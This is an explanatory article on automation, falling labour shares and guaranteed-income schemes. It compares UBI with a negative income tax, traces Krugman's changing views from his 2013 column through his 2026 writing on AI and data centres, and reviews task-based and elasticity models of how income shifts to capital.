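# Automation, falling marginal costs and the case for a guaranteed income

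## Wages, profits, production costs and kinds of guaranteed income

Automation is the use of machines for work that people did before. A guaranteed income is any scheme that keeps everyone's income from falling below a set level. The two are linked by an old worry that if machines take over enough of the work, most of the money from production may go to the people who own the machines, and people who live by their labour may have too little to live on.

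Advances in AI have increased this worry. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, write that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically valuable work that people do, might produce immense output while taking many people's jobs. They add that even if plenty of well-paid jobs survive, a much larger part of income could go to owners, which would tend to increase inequality greatly. They list Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, among those who have endorsed paying everyone cash. The economist Milton Friedman proposed a form of this remedy as early as 1962, and Kearney and Mogstad (2019), in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*, note that the Nixon administration considered one.

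### How national income divides

National income is what a country's residents earn from production in a year, and in the United States most of it is pay. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts US national income for 2024 at $24.2 trillion.

| Type of income, US, 2024 | $ trillion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation of employees | 15.0 | 62% |
| Corporate profits | 3.8 | 16% |
| Income of the self-employed | 2.0 | 8% |
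| Rental income | 1.1 | 4% |
| Net interest | 0.2 | 1% |
| Taxes on production and smaller items | 2.1 | 9% |

Compensation includes $12.4 trillion of wages and salaries and $2.6 trillion of supplements, such as employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance. The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the rest.

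Capital income is income from owning things: profits, dividends, interest, rent and capital gains. These overlap, so they cannot simply be added up. Companies pay dividends out of profits. In 2024 American companies paid shareholders a little under two-thirds of their after-tax profits and kept the rest. Retained profits tend to raise a company's share price, and an owner who sells at the higher price makes a capital gain. National accounts exclude capital gains because a rise in the price of something that already exists is not production, so investors can make large gains in a year when the capital share hardly changes.

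A firm's profit depends partly on how its costs divide between fixed and marginal. Fixed cost is what the firm pays before it produces the first unit, and marginal cost is the cost of producing one more. A studio might spend $100 million on a film and almost nothing to stream it to one more viewer, whereas a bakery pays for flour, heat and labor with every loaf.

The labour share is hard to measure, mainly because of the self-employed. A plumber who owns her van and tools earns partly from her work and partly from her equipment, but her accounts show a single sum. The best-known American series, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), covers businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy, and is calculated by assuming that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees. According to *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, a methods article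 on the same series, the pay attributed to the self-employed in this way exceeded their entire income in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, implying that their shops and tools had negative earnings.

Workers' share of income also depends on which total is used. Pay in 2024 was 62% of national income but only 51.4% of gross domestic income, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026), a series from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Depreciation, the wearing-out of machines and buildings, accounts for most of the gap. It came to about $4.8 trillion that year, and gross measures include it while national income does not.

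None of these measures shows how pay is divided among workers. Labour income includes both chief executives' salaries and cleaners' wages, so pay could shift from cleaners to executives without changing the labour share.

Most households depend on pay. Personal income, which includes income from work, property and government payments such as pensions, ran at an annual rate of about $26.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Personal Income* (2026). Employee compensation was equal to about 60% of that. The typical working-age household probably depends on pay more than this average suggests, since richer households own most of the shares and government benefits go largely to people who are old, ill or poor. To live on capital instead, a household earning a 4% return needs $1 million to draw $40,000 a year. This is why Trammell and Ho worry most about people who would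 enter a world without wages with few savings.

### Smaller share, lower pay, fewer jobs

Public argument often runs together three claims: that workers get a smaller share of income, that pay is falling, and that jobs are disappearing. Any one of them can be true without the others. The labour share is total pay divided by the value of output. Divide both by the number of hours worked and the formula becomes

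labour share = pay per hour ÷ value of output per hour

Labor's share of income falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what an hour's work produces, even if both are growing and everyone has a job. An imaginary economy with 100 workers shows how labor's share, hourly pay and employment can move differently.

| | Workers | Pay per worker | Value of output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
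| Starting point | 100 | $50,000 | $8.0 million | 62.5% |
| Better machines, modest raises | 100 | $55,000 | $10.0 million | 55% |
| Layoffs in a slump | 80 | $50,000 | $6.4 million | 62.5% |
| Less output per worker, lower pay | 100 | $45,000 | $7.2 million | 62.5% |

With better machines, every worker's pay rises by 10%, but the labour share falls because output grows by 25% and the owners' income by 50%. In the slump, a fifth of the workers lose their jobs, but the labour share does not change.

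All three patterns appear in American data. In the third quarter of 2026 the labour share was 53.0%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947, yet over the previous four quarters hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation and hours worked rose 0.2%. Employers cut jobs in the six recessions between 1973 and 2009, but according to *Estimating the U.S. labor share* the share fell by only 0.2 of a percentage point on average between the peak and the trough. In single recessions it rose or fell by a point or more. It then fell by about 1.3 points in the three quarters after the trough, as output recovered before pay did.

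Pay can also lag behind output for a reason that has little to do with owners' share of income. From the early 1970s to about 2000, Americans' real hourly pay grew much more slowly than their output per hour, almost entirely because the two are adjusted for different prices. Statisticians adjust output for the prices of what businesses produce and adjust pay for the prices of what consumers buy, and consumer prices rose faster. Since 2000, the falling share of income that goes to workers has contributed more to the gap than in any earlier period.

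These distinctions affect the choice of remedy. A programme for people without jobs would not help workers in a country where everyone has a job but owners collect most of the growth.

### Who gets paid, and when payment stops

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, made to individuals rather than households, with no means test and no requirement to work or to show willingness to work. This definition comes from *About basic income*, published by the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association of supporters and researchers. It sets no amount, and supporters often disagree about how much to pay, according to an explainer on the LSE's blog site. Someone whose earnings rise from nothing to a million dollars a year still receives a UBI, although their tax bill will have grown by much more than the payment.

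A negative income tax is a payment to people with low incomes that shrinks at a set rate, called the withdrawal rate, as they earn more. A person with no earnings receives the full payment, called the floor. Dividing the floor by the withdrawal rate gives the break-even point, the level of earnings at which the payment reaches zero. Above that point, the person pays income tax in the ordinary way.

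Means-tested minimum income is the kind of guaranteed income closest to traditional welfare. The state tops up a household's income to a fixed line, usually after checking its savings as well as its earnings, and often requires adults who can work to look for it. In the strictest version, each dollar earned reduces the payment by a dollar, so the payment ends when earnings reach the line. If the line is $12,000, a person who earns $8,000 gets $4,000 and ends up with $12,000, the same as she would have had without the job. A negative income tax with the same $12,000 floor and a 30% withdrawal rate would leave her with $17,600.

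Guaranteed income is the general name for all of these, but the names of real schemes often don't match how they work. Ontario's "basic income" pilot offered a single person up to $16,989 a year, less half of anything they earned, so the payment ran out at earnings of about $34,000. A couple could get up to $24,027, well under twice the single rate. According to the LSE explainer, such payments are neither individual nor unconditional, so the pilot was not a UBI but something much closer to a negative income tax.

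### The same income by two routes

A UBI and a negative income tax can leave people with the same net income once taxes are counted, even though only the UBI sends money to billionaires. For example, a UBI of $12,000 a year funded by a flat 30% tax on all earnings gives the same net incomes as a negative income tax with a $12,000 floor, a 30% withdrawal rate and a 30% tax on earnings above the break-even point of $40,000 ($12,000 ÷ 0.30).

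| Earnings | UBI payment | Tax under UBI | Negative income tax payment | Tax above break-even | Net income, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $18,000 | $82,000 |

In both schemes, a person who earns *E* ends up with $12,000 + 0.7*E*. They keep 70 cents of every extra dollar they earn, so the reward for working more is also the same.

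Mankiw (2019), in *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)*, asked a group of Harvard undergraduates to choose between a transfer for the needy and a universal one, both based on $1,000 a month, a 20% rate and a break-even point of $60,000. More than 90% preferred the transfer for the needy, mostly because Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos do not need government money. But under the universal plan the rich pay more in tax than they receive, and somebody who earns $160,000 pays a net $20,000 under either plan. Friedman had made the same point in 2000, in a reply that Santens reprints in *Negative Income Tax is Not Cheaper Than Universal Basic Income*. He wrote that a basic income was "simply another way to introduce a negative income tax", so long as the income tax beside it had no exempt band at the bottom.

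The equivalence holds only when the rates match at every income, and some negative income taxes have no equivalent UBI with a flat tax. *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* uses a model fitted to American incomes and wealth, in which the optimal UBI pays everyone 7.2% of average income. A negative income tax achieved similar average welfare with a budget of only 2.3% of GDP, by paying the very poor generously and withdrawing the money quickly as income rises. However, fast withdrawal acts as a steep tax on the earnings of people just above the bottom.

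A UBI and a negative income tax pass different sums through the treasury even when they produce the same net incomes. If the four people in the $12,000 example were the whole population, the UBI would collect and pay out $48,000, and the negative income tax $18,000. Both budgets balance, but a newspaper could accurately report that the UBI costs more than two and a half times as much. Timing may also differ, because a UBI arrives the month after a layoff with no new paperwork, while a negative income tax can adjust only once the tax office learns that earnings have dropped.

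### Where people disagree

The dispute over automation and guaranteed income turns largely on three questions.

Sources disagree on whether income is moving to owners. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income and profits at a record share. The Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* counters that assumptions about unincorporated businesses can change both the level and the trend of the labour share.

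Some people would rather protect jobs or insure workers against losing pay than provide a guaranteed cash income. Others would spread ownership, either by giving each citizen income-yielding assets such as shares (universal basic capital) or by having a state investment fund hold the assets and distribute the returns (a sovereign wealth fund). Trammell and Ho see the choice between cash and ownership as a question of control, because people who live on a UBI depend on the government's continued willingness to tax and pay, while shareholders have their own votes and dividends.

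Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, conclude that a UBI would be "enormously expensive" if it were generous enough to leave poor families with more government support than they get now. They also conclude that households with no children, elderly or disabled members would receive a much larger share of the money than they do under existing programmes. Automation complicates funding, because a tax on wages raises less as wages shrink, and the state would then have to tax profits, consumption or wealth.

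## Krugman's 2013 argument about capital, labour and a minimum income

Paul Krugman won the 2008 Nobel prize in economics for work on trade and economic geography. In his New York Times column *Sympathy for the Luddites* (2013), he argued that a middle-class society could survive only if the state guaranteed a minimum income and paid for much of it by taxing profits and investment income. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, but Krugman's main example is a protest from a generation earlier.

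### The steps of the argument

In 1786 cloth workers around Leeds, a wool-making centre in northern England, protested against scribbling machines, which prepared wool fibres for spinning. *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers, 1786* appeared in the Leeds Intelligencer and the Leeds Mercury on 13 June, 227 years to the day before Krugman's column. Four men signed it on behalf of thousands. They calculated that a machine running day and night did the work of twenty men and needed eight to tend it, so each machine put twelve men out of work. They counted 170 machines south-west of Leeds and supposed there were nearly as many elsewhere, which by their estimate left about four thousand men without a living.

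Krugman quotes two of their questions, about how these men were to provide for their families and what trade their children could enter, and thinks both were sensible. Mechanisation raised British living standards only after a couple of generations, and the people it hurt most had often worked hard to acquire a skill that suddenly lost its value.

Krugman then discusses the view economists had held until recently, that modern technology raises demand for educated workers and lowers it for everyone else. On that view, the remedy is more education. He grants that this could explain why graduates pulled ahead of non-graduates, but not why the top 1% had gained far more than highly educated workers in general.

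It also fitted the years after 2000 badly. Until then, he writes, the division of income between wages and profits had been stable for decades. After that labour's share fell sharply, and the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, had just reported similar falls in many other countries. Krugman says one would expect this if technology were turning against workers worldwide. But it doesn't show that technology was the cause, since other possible causes, such as trade, also cross borders.

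Krugman's evidence about the future comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, which had listed a dozen technologies likely to disrupt existing markets. One was software able to do work that used to require a graduate. Krugman adds that advanced robots could replace some medical professionals as well as factory workers. He argues that educated workers are as likely as others to find themselves "displaced and devalued".

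Krugman thinks retraining fails for reasons the Leeds workers had already given. They asked who would feed their families while they learned a new trade, and what would happen if another machine then took that trade away. Something like this happened in cotton. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, spinning machines displaced many hand spinners, who moved into handloom weaving, an easily learned trade that paid well from about 1780 to 1800. Power looms then spread, and handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Krugman adds that today's students borrow heavily to learn skills the economy may no longer want. In *Talking AI With Martin Wolf* (2025), he recalled that young people had recently been told to learn to code, which turned out to be one of the things AI does well.

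Krugman concludes that education is no longer the answer to rising inequality, if it ever was, and that society needs a strong safety net, "one that guarantees not just health care but a minimum income". Because a growing share of income goes to capital, he argues, taxes on capital would have to pay for much of it.

Krugman's argument combines two claims, that technology devalues some workers' skills and that income is shifting from labour to capital, and either could be true without the other. Software could cut lawyers' pay and leave plumbers better off without changing labour's share of income. In that case there would be a reason to protect people whose skills lose value, but no special reason to raise the money from profits. If instead owners took a growing share while every trade kept its relative pay, taxing capital would make sense, but more and better training would fail for a different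 reason, because it would not give workers any assets. Krugman also calls his remedy "the only way" without comparing it with subsidies for low wages or wider ownership of shares.

### A minimum income of what kind?

Krugman does not say how large the minimum income should be, who should get it or whether it should shrink as people earn more, and his readers interpreted the term differently. BIEN, the basic income network, called it vague in a notice and observed that economists who use it usually mean something like a negative income tax. Four days after the column, Hern (2013), in *Basic income versus the robots*, cited Krugman in support of a UBI.

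The economic historian Robert Skidelsky suspected that Krugman meant something much narrower. Krugman had described a society in which people can count on a decent life "as long as they work hard and play by the rules". In *Playing by the Rules*, Skidelsky said this sounded like a top-up to wages, and objected that it makes no sense to top up wages that do not exist. He agreed that the money should come from capital but wanted a UBI, which would let ordinary people live outside the labour market as the rich always could. He drew on John Maynard Keynes, who in the 1930s had treated technological unemployment, which arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears, as a chance to shift society from work towards leisure.

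Skidelsky's objection is decisive only if jobs disappear. Krugman's column is mostly about people whose skills lose value and whose share of income falls, and many of them would still have jobs, but at lower pay. A wage top-up would help them but not people who could find no work. Krugman left "minimum income" undefined and so avoided choosing between the two cases.

### Technology or monopoly power

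Six months earlier Krugman had been less sure that technology was to blame. In his blog post "Rise of the Robots" (8 December 2012), he raised the possibility of capital-biased technological change, in which new technology raises demand for capital and, other things equal, lowers demand for labour. He warned that better education would do little to reduce inequality if the big rewards went to those with the most assets.

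Within two days, Krugman (2012) followed with a column, *Robots and robber barons*, which offered two explanations for record profits in a still-depressed economy and allowed that both might be partly true. The robots of the title were already making computer motherboards, and software was taking over some translation and legal research. The robber barons were companies with growing monopoly power, which could raise prices without passing the gains on to their employees. Krugman admitted that he did not know how much either explained.

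One reason Krugman took monopoly seriously was that interest rates were low. Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2012), a Brussels think tank's survey of the debate, records a puzzle raised by the economist Nick Rowe. If technology had made capital so much more useful, firms should have been rushing to invest, which would normally push up interest rates, yet rates after inflation were very low. Krugman answered that a firm with market power can earn a great deal on what it already owns and still see little point in expanding, because extra output would push down its own prices.

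The June column does not mention monopoly. If large firms were holding prices up and wages down, tougher competition law could address the problem directly, and a minimum income would not be the only remedy.

Others had already replied to the December pieces by pointing to human decisions. Naked Capitalism's *Robots Don't Destroy Jobs; Rapacious Corporate Executives Do* (2013) blamed corporate choices: permanent plant closings in the 1980s, the end of the one-company career in the 1990s and the globalisation of production in the 2000s. The economist Dean Baker questioned the simple account in which technology makes capital more productive, raising its price and lowering wages. In a post published on 26 December 2012 by the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, he noted that "capital" covers many different things, including patents, and that governments decide how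 long patents last and what they protect. Weaker patents on software or prescription drugs might leave the economy with considerably less "capital". If a drug costs $5 to make and sells for $200 because of a patent, the owner's profit depends as much on patent law as on the drug itself. Baker concluded that any bias toward capital is almost certainly in part a result of policy.

Criticism in the socialist magazine Jacobin was harsher. In *Robots and Liberalism*, which Jacobin also ran, Frase (2012) accepted Krugman's facts but argued that liberals had no answer to them. If production needs ever more robots and ever fewer people, he argued, trying to raise pay will either fail or hold back useful machines. Like Baker, he pointed to the role of property law, arguing that when technology makes goods so abundant that prices collapse, owners seek new legal rights to keep the goods scarce. He preferred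 shorter working hours and what he called the decommodification of labour, which means making people less dependent on selling their time. When Krugman's June column appeared, Jacobin's *Sympathy for Paul Krugman* attacked the word "we" in his question about what we are going to do, complaining that the Times had discovered an old problem only when it reached the middle class.

### Work as well as income

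The Leeds petitioners offer awkward support for a minimum income, because they wanted merchants and clothiers to discourage the machines so that men could keep their work. They expected families without work to "fall to the Parish", meaning live on local poor relief, and listed this among the harms. They also feared that their boys would drift into crime if raised without a trade.

A minimum income would address one of the two questions that Krugman quotes, how the men were to provide for their families. It would also meet their objection to retraining, because it would support the household during the second apprenticeship. It would leave open the question of what trade to apprentice their children to. Acemoglu and Johnson, drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, describe a further loss that cash would not have made up for. Weavers who had worked at home had to enter factories, where they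 worked long hours under close supervision.

Skidelsky's reply is that people cling to work partly because they need it to live, and that an income would free them to find other things to do. The petition cannot settle the matter, because the petitioners had never been offered a secure income without work. It does show that some of the people Krugman cites in support cared about having a trade for its own sake as well as for the wage.

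### Ricardo's change of mind

Krugman's other historical witness is David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his main book. In it Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, called his earlier doctrine an error and wrote that replacing human labour with machines is "often very injurious" to labourers. (In 2012 Krugman had placed the chapter in the first edition of 1817, which does not contain it.)

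Ricardo supported the change with an example. A capitalist owns £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities that he uses to pay his workers. One year he has half the workers build a machine.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
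| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. He is as rich as before, but he can employ less than half as much labour.

Ricardo's result depends on his assumption that the machine is paid for with money that would otherwise have gone to wages. He recognised this, and wrote that inventions usually arrive gradually and mostly affect where new savings are invested. He also expected cheaper goods to help people save more, and the extra capital to bring back demand for workers. He opposed discouraging machinery because he thought the capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

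The reason Ricardo changed his mind is uncertain. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that the economist John Barton persuaded him, because Ricardo had rejected Barton's argument in 1817. They think events are the likelier cause. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819, when handloom weavers were protesting about their wages, and in August of that year the authorities violently broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester.

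### Krugman's views since 2013

For some years Krugman moved away from blaming technology. During the 2020 presidential race, Democratic candidate Andrew Yang warned of mass job losses from automation and proposed $1,000 a month for every adult. In *Democrats, Avoid the Robot Rabbit Hole*, Krugman (2019) called the proposal "an inadequate solution to an imaginary problem". He argued that if machines were replacing workers quickly, output per worker would be rising quickly, but it had grown less than half as much from 2007 to 2018 as in the previous 11 years.

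Slow productivity growth is good evidence against Yang's claim about jobs but much weaker evidence against Krugman's own 2013 claim, because the labour share can fall even when output per hour grows slowly. In January 2013 Krugman told the radio programme Marketplace, in *Paul Krugman on tech's great divergence*, that technological change had not sped up but had "gone off in a different direction".

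In *Do the math*, published two years after the attack on Yang, Krugman gave more weight to the decline of unions and workers' loss of bargaining power. He estimated that Yang's plan would cost well over $3 trillion a year and still be grossly inadequate for people who lost their jobs. But he wrote that big universal payments financed by taxes on wealth and capital income might make sense if robots were taking all the good jobs and causing a huge shift of income to capital.

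Krugman returned to the subject, and to Ricardo, because of AI. In *Technology and Jobs*, Krugman (2025) judged that Ricardo had been too pessimistic about the very long run but may have been right about the early nineteenth century. He also doubted that AI would destroy as many jobs as people feared. In *The New Inequality*, Krugman (May 2026) wrote that the main story since 2000 had been the growing rewards to a small group living off its assets.

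Then on 21 June, Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, praised Ricardo for admitting a mistake and announced a change in his own views. He was "somewhat less pessimistic" about capital and labour than a few months before, "or at least more skeptical about some of the extreme scenarios". But he was increasingly worried about what AI would do to the pay for many traditionally valuable skills, much as the Leeds workers had worried about theirs.

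Krugman's optimism lasted less than four months. On 11 October, in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) called his new view "much more pessimistic" because of the scale of spending on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. A large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and, once running, employs between 50 and 150 people. There is about $700,000 of fixed assets per American worker, so the same money spent elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Large technology companies may spend more than $10 trillion through 2032, and by this comparison that capital would employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would elsewhere. Krugman expects the weaker demand for labour to hold down wages, not to raise unemployment by ten million.

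This is close to Ricardo's example, with data centres in place of the machine, and it could happen even if AI were bad at people's jobs. The harm arises only if the money would otherwise have gone into homes and factories. As evidence that it would have, Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, relies on figures showing that other business investment has fallen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023 while investment in information technology has risen. In the 1990s technology boom other investment rose too, largely because foreigners supplied the funds, and he sees no such inflow now. Even if the money is being diverted, the ten million is a rough figure, because a factory that receives another $700,000 may spend it on better equipment for its existing workers.

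A week later, Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, wrote that the AI boom probably would not cause mass unemployment but would slow wage growth, might even reduce real wages and would speed up the fall in labour's share. In 2021 he had made the case for large universal payments conditional on both a shift of income to capital and the loss of all the good jobs, and he now expected only the shift of income.

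## How automation can move income from wages to owners

Krugman now expects AI to hold pay down without putting masses of people out of work. To see how both could happen, it helps to rearrange the formula for the labour share:

average pay = labour share × output per worker

By definition, average pay equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. This does not explain why pay changes, but it shows how much output must grow to offset a fall in labour's share. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and labour's share is 60%, so average pay is $60,000. If machines cut labour's share to 50%, pay rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20%. If output per worker grows by 10%, pay falls to $55,000, while owners' income rises from $40,000 to $55,000 per worker. Automation tends to both raise output and lower labour's share, and most of the theory concerns which effect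 is larger.

### Work as a range of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks and assume that either people or capital, including software, can do each one. Making a shirt, for example, requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport. They use this approach because economists had long modelled new technology as making workers or machines better at everything they already did, whereas an industrial robot takes over the welding without making the welder faster.

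Picture the tasks along a line one unit long, with those that suit machines best on the left and those that suit people best on the right. Machines do everything up to a point *I*, and people do the rest, up to the end of the line at *N*. Automation moves *I* to the right. New kinds of work move *N* to the right, and in this simplified version an old task drops off the left end whenever a new one arrives. In the simplest case, firms spend a fixed fraction of their costs on each task whatever its price, and then

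labour share = *N* − *I*

which is the fraction of tasks that people do. A fall in the labour share from 60% to 50% means that machines have taken over a tenth of all tasks.

Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because machines take over workers' tasks, and it always reduces labour's share of the industry's income. The productivity effect raises demand for workers in the tasks that machines have not taken, because firms automate to save money and the savings let the economy produce more. New tasks that people do better than machines create a reinstatement effect, which raises both the demand for labour and the labour share.

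As horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced farmhands in the United States, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Demand for labour across the economy still grew. Production shifted towards industry, where more of the income went to wages, and industry's own labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute that rise to new factory jobs and, later, clerical ones.

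### How much cheaper, and how many machines

The productivity effect is only as large as the cost saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore conclude that mediocre machines are more dangerous to workers than brilliant ones, contrary to most popular worry about robots. They call the mediocre ones "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. It displaces the people who answered the phone, but the service is poor and the saving small, so it creates little new demand for labour. By the same logic, automation does more for workers in countries where labour is scarce and expensive, such as ageing Germany and Japan, than where wages are low.

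Pay also depends on how many machines the economy builds in response. In the simple case above, suppose machines take over a tenth of all tasks and can at first do them for half of what workers cost, while the number of workers stays the same.

| | Before | After, with no extra capital | After, with 72% more capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $105,000 | $138,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | 50% |
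| Average pay | $60,000 | $52,500 | $68,900 |

In the middle column, firms spread the existing capital over more tasks. Capital becomes scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and pay falls by an eighth. In the last column, people keep saving and investing until a machine costs no more to use than it did at the start. Firms' costs have fallen and owners earn the same return per machine as before, so competition passes the whole gain to workers, whose pay rises by 15%. If the machines had been only a tenth cheaper than the workers, pay would have risen by about 2%.

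The last column depends on the strong assumptions that there is one kind of worker, that firms compete hard, and that savers will fund any amount of investment at the old rate of return. A firm with monopoly power could keep the gain for its shareholders. Displaced workers who cannot do the remaining tasks could be worse off even if average pay rose. Krugman's fear about data centres is essentially the case in the middle column, where new machines draw capital away from everything else.

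Extra capital may also lower wages. In *Capital and Wages*, Acemoglu (2024) first proves the textbook result that more capital never lowers wages if markets are competitive and technology stays fixed, because each worker then has more to work with. But when technology can respond, abundant capital gives firms more reason to develop and adopt machines that replace people, and if that response is strong enough, wages fall. In his growth model, a higher saving rate lowers wages at first and can slow their growth afterwards, although wages still rise in the long run.

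### Why routine tasks went first

For most of the computer age, machines took over work that people could reduce to explicit rules, such as calculating a payroll or welding the same seam a thousand times. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described this pattern in 2003 and called such work routine. Much of it was in factories and offices, in the middle of the pay scale. Driving through traffic or deciding what a patient's scan shows resisted automation because people who do these things well cannot write down how they do them.

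Machine learning removes that obstacle because a system can learn from a large set of scans labelled with the right answers, without anyone having to state the rules. AI therefore exposes tasks that earlier automation did not affect, including highly paid ones in law, medicine and scientific research. This undermines the old advice that people should move into non-routine work, and it explains Krugman's remark that educated workers are as exposed as others.

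The order in which machines take over tasks also affects wages. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a Stanford talk on automation and growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that the next tasks to be automated are, on average, those with the highest labour costs because people do them slowly. They link this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are easy for computers, and the reverse. If they are right, each step of automation saves a lot of money by replacing expensive work, and so-so automation is the exception.

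### The elasticity of substitution

Automation is one route to a larger share for owners. Another is for owners simply to pile up more capital, with no change in which tasks machines can do. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when prices change:

σ = % change in capital per worker ÷ % change in wages relative to the cost of using capital

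In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) gives an example in which pay rises 10% relative to the price of equipment and employers respond by giving each worker 20% more equipment. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and labor is then 2.

The same formula gives the change in relative wages when capital per worker changes. If capital per worker rises by 10%, an elasticity (σ) of 2 means that wages rise by 5% relative to the cost of capital. Owners then have 10% more capital per worker to rent out, and its price relative to wages falls by only about 5%, so their income grows faster than workers'. With an elasticity of 0.5, relative wages rise by 20%, so workers' income grows faster. When capital grows faster than the workforce, its share of income therefore rises only if σ is above 1. For example, if capital's share starts at 40% and capital per worker doubles with nothing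 else changing, the share falls to about 36% when σ is 0.8, stays at 40% when σ is 1 and rises to about 49% when σ is 2.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. For American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8. Estimates for single firms run from 0.4 to 0.7, and the industry figure is higher because customers can also switch from firms that use a lot of labour to firms that use less. Low estimates were the basis of the main theoretical objection to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely. Rognlie (2016) objected that accumulation raises capital's share only if the elasticity is high enough, and found that the long-run rise in capital's share, after depreciation, came entirely from housing. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell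 and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for low substitutability in the United States.

A low elasticity does not protect workers from automation, however. Acemoglu and Restrepo's general formula keeps the two routes apart:

labour share = 1 ÷ (1 + [(1 − Γ) ÷ Γ] × [cost of capital ÷ wage]^(1 − σ))

Here Γ (gamma) is the weight of the tasks that people do, and the cost of capital and the wage are both adjusted for how much each unit can produce. When σ is 1, the last bracket drops out and the labour share equals Γ, as in the simple case. Accumulating capital changes the last bracket, and its effect on the labour share depends on σ. Automation lowers Γ, which cuts the labour share at any value of σ. Showing that σ is below 1 therefore answers Piketty's argument, but it does not show that automation leaves the labour share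 unchanged. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that σ cannot be estimated from economy-wide data, because in such data a change in who does which task looks like easy substitution between capital and labour.

### Could owners end up with almost everything?

Trammell and Patel agree with Piketty's critics that, in the past, accumulating more capital has not kept raising owners' share of income. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so as capital accumulates, its returns fall enough to limit owners' share, and workers gain. But if robots and computers could do every job, including building more robots, new machines would stay useful however many there were. Owners' share of income, which has historically moved between 20% and 40%, would then approach 100%.

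In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) places the same claim in a longer history. Land was the bottleneck before industrialisation. Labour became the bottleneck in the industrial age because factories could produce more machines but not more workers. AGI and capable robots would let factories produce labour too. Korinek argues that if labour loses its value, the gains go mainly to the owners of capital.

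Those who disagree point to the work that machines still cannot do. Suppose a company's report needs drafting and checking, which each cost $100 when people do them. Machines take over the drafting and its cost falls to $1, but a person still has to do the checking. People then receive about 99% of the report's cost, even though machines do half the tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that services such as live music become more expensive relative to manufactured goods because musicians cannot play a quartet any faster.

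Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". When machines take over a task, owners' share of income rises. As the task becomes cheaper, it takes up a shrinking fraction of spending, which lowers owners' share. If the two effects balance, automation can continue for generations with a steady labour share. A summary in IESE Insight, published by a Spanish business school, describes the result as a constant and positive labour share for essential tasks that still need people.

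The drafting example exaggerates checkers' gains because it allows no substitution between drafting and checking. If firms could skimp on checking and buy ten times as many drafts, checkers would gain much less. The argument also requires some essential task to stay difficult for machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which this condition fails. In the model, machines improve as data accumulates, and their productivity grows without limit in every task at comparable rates. Capital eventually becomes cheaper than labour for almost all tasks, and labour's share of income disappears. The proof depends on its assumption about how data from some tasks helps with others, but it shows that Baumol's reasoning depends on some tasks continuing to lag behind.

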